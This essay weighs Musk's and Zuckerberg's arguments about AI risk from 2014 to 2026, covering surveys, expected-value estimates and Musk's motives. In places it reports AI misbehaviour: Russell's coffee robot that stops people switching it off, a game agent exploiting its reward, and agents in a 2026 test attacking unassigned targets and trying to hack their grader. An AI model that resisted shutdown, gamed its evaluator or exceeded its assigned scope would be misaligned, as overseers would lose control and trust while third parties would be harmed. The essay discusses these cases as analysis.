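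Comparing a delay in AI with an existential risk requires counting lives worldwide. Road crashes killed about 1.35 million people a year at the time, out of a population of about 7.5 billion. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.018% chance of everyone dying. The delay would therefore be worth it if it reduced the probability of human extinction by more than about 1 in 5,600.

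The result of that calculation depends on how likely a person thinks catastrophe is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates, including 10–30% from Musk and below 0.01% from LeCun. At LeCun's estimate, a year's delay would do more harm than good even if it removed the whole risk. At Musk's lowest estimate, the delay would be justified if it removed about 1/560 of the risk. These are casual estimates, and the people listed define catastrophe differently, but the estimates explain why the two camps found each other's positions baffling. The calculation also leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for delay, and every benefit of AI other than safer roads, which would strengthen the case for speed.

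Zuckerberg's argument was weaker as a reply to Musk, who had asked for oversight of AI, not an end to it. Musk was also building self-driving cars. A few weeks after the 2014 dinner, he phoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on them at Tesla. In 2018 he made Zuckerberg's own point when he scolded reporters for ignoring the deaths that autonomous driving could prevent. Metz found this remarkable in a man who called AI a danger to humanity, but a person can consistently want software that drives a car and fear a superintelligence. Zuckerberg's argument was stronger against Musk's statement in Providence that regulators should be able to make every team pause. Self-driving cars and more general AI systems rely on many of the same techniques, and a pause for every team would have delayed the cars too.

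### Whether alarm does harm

Some researchers thought Musk was distracting people from existing problems. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, complained that he and others had tried without success to teach Musk "about real vs. imaginary dangers of AI." François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular tool for building AI programs, said the greatest threat was mass control of the population through armies of propaganda bots. That worry was uncomfortably close to Facebook's own business, and the following April Zuckerberg spent two days answering questions in Congress about data privacy and the misinformation that had spread on Facebook before the 2016 election.

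There is little sign that talk of extinction crowded out such concerns. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) compared their survey of AI researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups most often chose the same three harms: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues suspect that the current debate alienates the public, but they did not measure this.

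Musk's warnings may also have done some good. Allan Dafoe, who studied AI governance at Oxford, told Metz in 2018 that people could now talk about the risks "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". By then DeepMind and OpenAI both had groups working on safety. Musk cannot take all the credit for that, but it counts against the idea that his warnings were simply harmful. Whether they were irresponsible depends mostly on whether the danger was real, and Zuckerberg had offered only optimism on that question.

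### LeCun and the wish to dominate

LeCun argued that people tend to assume a very intelligent machine would want to take over because they confuse intelligence with the desire for power. In a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he traced that desire to evolution, which made humans social animals that compete for status. AI did not evolve that way, they argued, so it would have no drive to dominate unless somebody built one in. This is a good answer to the images of the *Terminator* films and the demon, both of which Musk had used.

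It does not answer the worry about misspecified goals, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's example of the system that computes digits of pi had already shown. Stuart Russell made the same argument to LeCun in an online debate in 2019, using the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. As an illustration, suppose the robot gets 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off on the way. Its expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it first makes sure that nobody can switch it off. It therefore prevents people from switching it off, even though it has no survival instinct and no interest in power.

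LeCun replied that only a foolish engineer would build such a robot, and that a sensible one would add a penalty for harming people. In the example, any penalty above 0.01 is enough. The real disagreement is over whether engineers will think of every penalty they need, or at least discover the missing ones while mistakes still do little harm. LeCun expected engineers to learn by trial and error, as they do with other machines.

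There was already a harmless example of a missing penalty in 2018. OpenAI had trained a program to win points in a boat-racing game, and it collected them by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. In the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nothing suggests that they wanted to rule anybody, so LeCun was right about the motive, but they broke in without it. The damage was minimal, though, and people discovered the break-in, so the engineers did get their chance to learn.

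### What AI researchers thought

In March 2018 Oren Etzioni told a conference that the case for worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey published the year before, had already made that hard to defend. The survey was sent to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of the 1,634 people reached replied. It asked about the long-run effect of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probabilities were 5% for an outcome described as "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)", 25% for a good outcome and 20% for an extremely good one. Of the respondents, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks, and 12% wanted less.

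So the typical researcher was more hopeful than Musk but did not dismiss what he feared. Researchers also expected such machines to take a long time, and gave them an even chance of arriving within 45 years. At least one nearer milestone came sooner than they predicted. They expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was doing it in late 2022.

The latest comparable survey with published results drew responses from 2,778 researchers in October 2023, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One version of the question asked for the probability of AI causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher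 because some respondents gave very high probabilities. The group that runs the survey repeated it in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

Critics object to how the survey frames its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them presupposed the outlook of people who already expected doom. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks before extinction came up. She adds that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This makes it unlikely that a worried minority produced the result. But these respondents may have been guessing, since people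 who have hardly considered a question may pick 5% to mean "unlikely, but who knows".

O'Donovan and colleagues got very different results by asking an open question. In the summer of 2024, they asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and analyzed 4,260 completed surveys. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%, and 87% of respondents thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks. These results are compatible with a median of 5%, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud. The survey's response rate was also low. They report 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analyzed came from about 4% of the people they invited.

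None of these researchers had seen the events of 2026. In November of that year, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is an opinion about policy, so it cannot be compared directly with the earlier medians, but it is much closer to Musk's position than to Zuckerberg's.

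### The same quarrel in 2026

In early August 2026, soon after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins by their models, Meta reported a similar case, according to ABC News. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower AI development. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a more capable group of agents, behaving as OpenAI's had, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

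Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reported that Musk responded, "Dario is right".

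Zuckerberg disagreed, writing in a post on 15 September that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that companies face "significant liability" if they cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, quotes him as saying that "People won’t want to use agents that are misaligned with them". He said Meta had held back its own AI agent, Muse, for several months on safety grounds without first calling for everyone else to do the same.

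Demand rewards an agent that does what its user wants, but Hugging Face was not the user in OpenAI's test, and customers have much less reason to punish a company for harm to strangers. Liability is supposed to cover those strangers, and it works when a court can put a price on the harm and the company can pay it. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims that it had misled consumers about the harm its platforms might do to children, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). A settlement of that size is a real deterrent, but it came long after the conduct. Amodei's scenario involves hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which many companies could not pay, and nobody would be left to sue after an existential catastrophe.

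Karpf (2026) raised a better objection to Amodei's plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A slowdown agreed among competitors could protect whoever is ahead.

Amodei's essay also counts against Musk's position in the 2017 argument. A delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to reduce the risk. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense even in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the pause that Musk wanted regulators to be able to order in 2017 would have done almost nothing to reduce the risk, though an agency that gathered information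 could still have been useful.

By 2026 extra time was more valuable, but a delay might also postpone greater benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would be justified only if it cut the risk of extinction by almost 0.4 percentage points, about twenty times the figure for road deaths. Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the danger "greatly", which would easily meet that test for anyone who puts the initial risk of extinction at 5%. He also told a conference that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value of the technology they already had. If so, releasing new models more slowly would postpone fewer benefits than the calculation assumes.

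Musk changed his position less than Zuckerberg did. He had argued in 2017 that companies in a race cannot slow down alone, and the coordinated slowdown he endorsed in 2026 follows from that argument. But he had wanted a government agency to impose the slowdown, while much of Amodei's plan begins with the companies. Musk's endorsement was only three words long, so it is unclear which parts of the plan he accepts.

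In September 2026 Zuckerberg told NBC News that "a lot of rhetoric" was "filled with doom" and that he was quite optimistic. His tone was the same as in 2017, but his argument had changed. In 2017 he said he did not understand the doomsday scenarios, and he defended speed for the sake of safer cars and better medicine. In 2026 he accepted that a lab may need to stop and fix a dangerous model, but he disputed who should decide when to slow down. He also recommended spending most computing power on serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement".

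### Benefits within five to ten years

Zuckerberg's 2017 forecast, which runs to July 2027, has so far been more accurate than Musk's 2014 forecast. AI now predicts the shapes of proteins well enough that its developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Zuckerberg promised better diagnosis, and in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29% more cancers than those who did not. But his phrase "so many improvements" is so vague that almost any useful product would count towards it.

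Anyone can check Zuckerberg's forecast about self-driving cars, which was too optimistic. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but there are far too few of them to affect the national number of road deaths. About 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024, more than in the year he made the forecast.

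## Whether Musk's own conduct fits his warnings

Since the demon remark, Musk has co-founded one AI laboratory, OpenAI, and founded another, xAI. His critics argue that he would stay out of the field if he believed his own warning that AI is an existential risk, so either he is insincere or he is putting his own gain ahead of other people's lives. During the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyer brought up the danger of extinction, and the judge said it was ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field. Musk isn't alone in this. Wright (2026), in *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies*, recalls that Sam Altman said AI could "lead to the end of the world" shortly before he and Musk co-founded OpenAI.

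A person can fear AI and still build it because he thinks it will be safer if he takes part. Musk says this is his position, so the charge that his conduct contradicts his warnings depends on whether his reason is a good one.

The objection also fails to separate whether Musk believed the warnings, whether he gained from them and whether they were true. Someone who sells flood insurance may profit from warning of a flood and still believe the warning, but neither fact affects whether the flood comes. Even a sincere warning that costs the speaker money can be false. Motive matters only where a speaker asks for trust, as Musk did when he told the governors about his "exposure" to the most advanced systems. A listener who doubts his motives should discount that claim, but not his argument that a law cannot undo the end of civilization, which doesn't depend on who makes it.

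### Evidence that he believed them

In January 2015 Musk committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute held an open competition that drew nearly 300 applications, and that July it awarded about $7 million to 37 teams, with Stuart Russell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among the recipients. The money paid researchers to look for productive work on a problem where Andrew Ng could see none. The gift is the best early evidence that Musk was sincere, because it gave him no shares or product. However, it was less than a thousandth of his fortune, which Forbes put at about $12 billion.

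Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. He told the journalist Steven Levy that he and his co-founders could have stayed out of AI or pressed for regulation, or they could "participate with the right structure", alongside people who cared about safety. He also thought the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group had all the power. That view is hard to reconcile with his August 2014 post comparing AI with nuclear weapons, since few people would argue that distributing those widely makes them safer. He also didn't hold it firmly. Within a month, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to him that the laboratory should share less of its science as it got closer to building advanced AI, and Musk replied, "Yup."

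In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. He kept warning about AI after he had an AI company of his own to protect. That September he told US senators that AI could do great good but could also destroy civilization, according to *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023).

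His support for California's SB 1047 carried more risk for his own business. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, the bill would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In August 2024 Musk called it "a tough call" and said that the state should probably pass it. The governor vetoed it a month later. The bill would have covered xAI's large models too, and compliance costs usually weigh more on a newcomer than on Google, which weakens the cynical view that Musk wanted to burden the companies ahead of him.

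### Evidence of self-interest

Maureen Dowd reported in *Vanity Fair* in March 2017 that some people in Silicon Valley thought Musk was less interested in saving the world than in polishing his brand. They said his story of good against evil helped him hire talented people cheaply and develop AI for his own cars and rockets. Dowd did not name these critics, and they offered little proof of this motive. But three months after the article, Tesla hired Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, to run the vision software for its self-driving system. The claim about cheap talent is harder to believe, since OpenAI paid Sutskever about $1.9 million in 2016, though other companies had offered him more.

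While in Providence that July, Musk also talked privately with governors about the state laws against Tesla's direct sales. He could lobby for Tesla and still mean his warnings about extinction, but the lobbying undercuts his later account of the trip. In September 2018 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had met all 50 governors and talked about "just the AI danger". Far fewer governors had attended, and AI took up only part of his session.

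On stage in Providence, Musk predicted that most AI companies would object to regulation, but "not mine". He later backed SB 1047, and in July 2025 xAI agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, though it called other parts of the code harmful to innovation. That December xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish information about their training data. So his company does object to some regulation, but less to rules about catastrophic risk, which is roughly what one would expect if Musk meant his warnings.

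The timing of xAI's founding looks worse. Musk incorporated the company in Nevada on 9 March 2023, and the pause letter is dated 22 March. A company with no model had nothing to lose from a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and could have used the time to catch up. Musk did not stop work himself, and xAI released its first model that November, though it was weaker than GPT-4 and so within the letter's terms. In a sworn deposition for the OpenAI lawsuit, he denied that he had signed because of the new company and said he had wanted to urge caution. Thousands of people who did not own an AI company also signed, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, so there was a respectable case for the letter whatever Musk's motive was. But he should have told the public that he was starting a competitor.

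Musk has clearly gained from building AI. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, went public in June 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the first day's trading added about $180 billion to his wealth. Much of that gain reflects rockets and satellites. It also came from the technology rather than from his warnings, which if anything give investors a reason to stay away.

### What the OpenAI lawsuit added

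Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had turned a charity he had funded, with roughly $40 million, into a business. In his deposition he said he had helped found OpenAI because he feared that Google would have a monopoly on AI, and because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not seem to take safety seriously. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since his case depended on OpenAI having had a charitable purpose, but a message Altman sent him in May 2015 supports his account. Altman wrote that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

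Other emails from the case show that he wanted control. In 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company, and Musk asked for a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive. Sutskever wrote back that Musk claimed not to want to control the final, most powerful AI, but had shown in the negotiations that "absolute control" was "extremely important" to him. He argued that the founders had set up OpenAI partly to prevent an AI dictatorship, so they should not create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. Musk left the board in February 2018.

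This is the most damaging evidence about his motives that I would give weight to, because his colleagues wrote it directly to him at the time.

Musk's desire for control over AI does not show that he disbelieved his warnings, because a man who thinks that AI could destroy civilization, and who trusts nobody else with it, would also want control.

In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* calls the case "a losing battle in court".

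### If someone will build it anyway

Musk has defended himself in much the same way since 2015. In October 2026 he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that no individual can stop the worldwide AI competition, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). He said a person can either watch from outside or take part, and that someone who takes part may be able to steer it.

His own race argument counts against this. Each new company, however careful, gives the others one more rival to fear. Let *r* be the probability of catastrophe if one of the existing developers gets to superintelligence first, and *s* the lower probability if the careful newcomer does. The newcomer has a chance *p* of getting there first, and its presence makes everyone hurry, which raises the risk by *d* whoever wins. The risk is then

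(1 − *p*)(*r* + *d*) + *p*(*s* + *d*) = *r* − *p*(*r* − *s*) + *d*,

so entering the race makes the world safer only if *p*(*r* − *s*) is greater than *d*. Suppose the existing developers carry a 20% risk and the newcomer would halve it. With a one-in-four chance of winning, the newcomer removes 2.5 percentage points of risk, and entry is worthwhile if the extra haste adds less than that. With a one-in-twenty chance, it removes only half a point.

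xAI does poorly on both counts. Musk told staff in August 2026 that it had fallen behind, which makes *p* small. It is also hard to argue that *s* is lower than *r*. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had received Musk's $10 million ten years earlier, twice graded AI companies on safety. It gave xAI a D both times, below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The formula leaves out the good a company can do without winning, such as publishing safety methods or persuading its rivals to accept common rules. OpenAI is the obvious test. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a partial transcript of his July 2026 interview with The Economist, Musk says that founding OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and the later departure of the people who started Anthropic, had unintended "knock-on effects that accelerated AI". He concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration", so a person can be sad about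 it "or join the club". One could as easily conclude that the last attempt to make AI safer by joining the race had backfired, and that he should not have tried again.

Musk also gave up on restraint because he thought his efforts to get AI regulated had failed. "This was futile," he told Rogan in 2018. "I tried for years. Nobody listened." That was a fair description at the time but a poor guide to the future, since state and European laws followed. If one man cannot stop AI, that is a reason to keep asking for the regulator he had wanted in Providence.

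### From July to October 2026

In the July interview, Musk guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and thought it unlikely that people would still be in control in ten. The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. He said the risk was "not zero" but did not repeat the figure, and when she pressed him he talked about the eventual heat death of the universe. She asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had that chance of blowing up. He answered that nobody can do anything about it. A passenger can refuse to board a rocket, but most of the people exposed to the risk from AI have had no say in building it.

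"Let's enjoy the ride is my philosophy at this point," Musk said in an interview. He recorded it the day before OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). The Economist observed that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". It does, but his fatalism predates his AI fortune. In 2018 he told Rogan that he worried less than before, mostly because he had become more fatalistic. In July 2025 he said that he would want to be around to see advanced AI even if it turned out badly for humanity (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

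Musk's position has changed as well as his tone. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. In 2026 he said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. This later view is close to what Zuckerberg had told him in 2017.

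In August, Musk reportedly told the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought, that AI was bound to become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, relays this account from a report in The Information based on five anonymous insiders. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, called the reasoning self-serving and asked why it would matter who builds AI first if nobody can control it.

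Musk's answer, which he gave to Isaacson in October, is that the first builders might shape what an AI values even if they cannot command it afterwards. He wants to make AI seek the truth and be curious about the universe, so that it finds human civilization worth preserving. He also warned against forcing a model to accept contradictions, and gave the example of HAL 9000, the computer he had compared to a puppy when he spoke at MIT. In his reading, HAL was ordered to deliver the crew but also to hide the mission's purpose from them, and killed them to satisfy both orders.

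This makes his August reason coherent but not convincing. An AI that finds people interesting could still confine them or keep only a few. Musk expects a superintelligence to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. People find chimpanzees fascinating but have destroyed so much of their habitat that the species is endangered. Any developer who trusts his own values more than his rivals' can also use this argument to justify racing.

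Musk's remedy has changed most. In 2017 he wanted a government agency that could make every company pause. In July 2026 he proposed giving the leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, a week or two to inspect each other's models before release and report any dangers to Washington and Beijing. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Musk wanted government to step in only as a last resort. According to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), he repeated the idea on 15 September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, where he said that companies should not assess their own models and could start reviewing each other's without waiting for a new regulator.

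Rivals have the skill to find faults in each other's models and a commercial reason to report them. They also have a reason to exaggerate faults to delay a competitor, or to be lenient with each other. An inspection just before release would have come too late to prevent the July break-ins, which happened during testing.

According to the same report, Musk later explained that by "Dario is right" he meant he agreed with Amodei that the risk was serious, not with all of Amodei's plan for slowing down and regulating AI. At the summit he also mocked people at OpenAI and Anthropic for announcing a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then asking investors how many shares they would like. But he had named odds at least that high himself, and had sold shares in SpaceX three months earlier.

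Musk's view of the danger has hardly changed. He still thinks AI will outgrow human control and that no company can hold it back alone. In September 2026 he reposted his 2014 comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Карымова (2026), in *Маск напомнил о своем давнем предупреждении об угрозе искусственного интеллекта*, reported that he added only a short note that the post was twelve years old.
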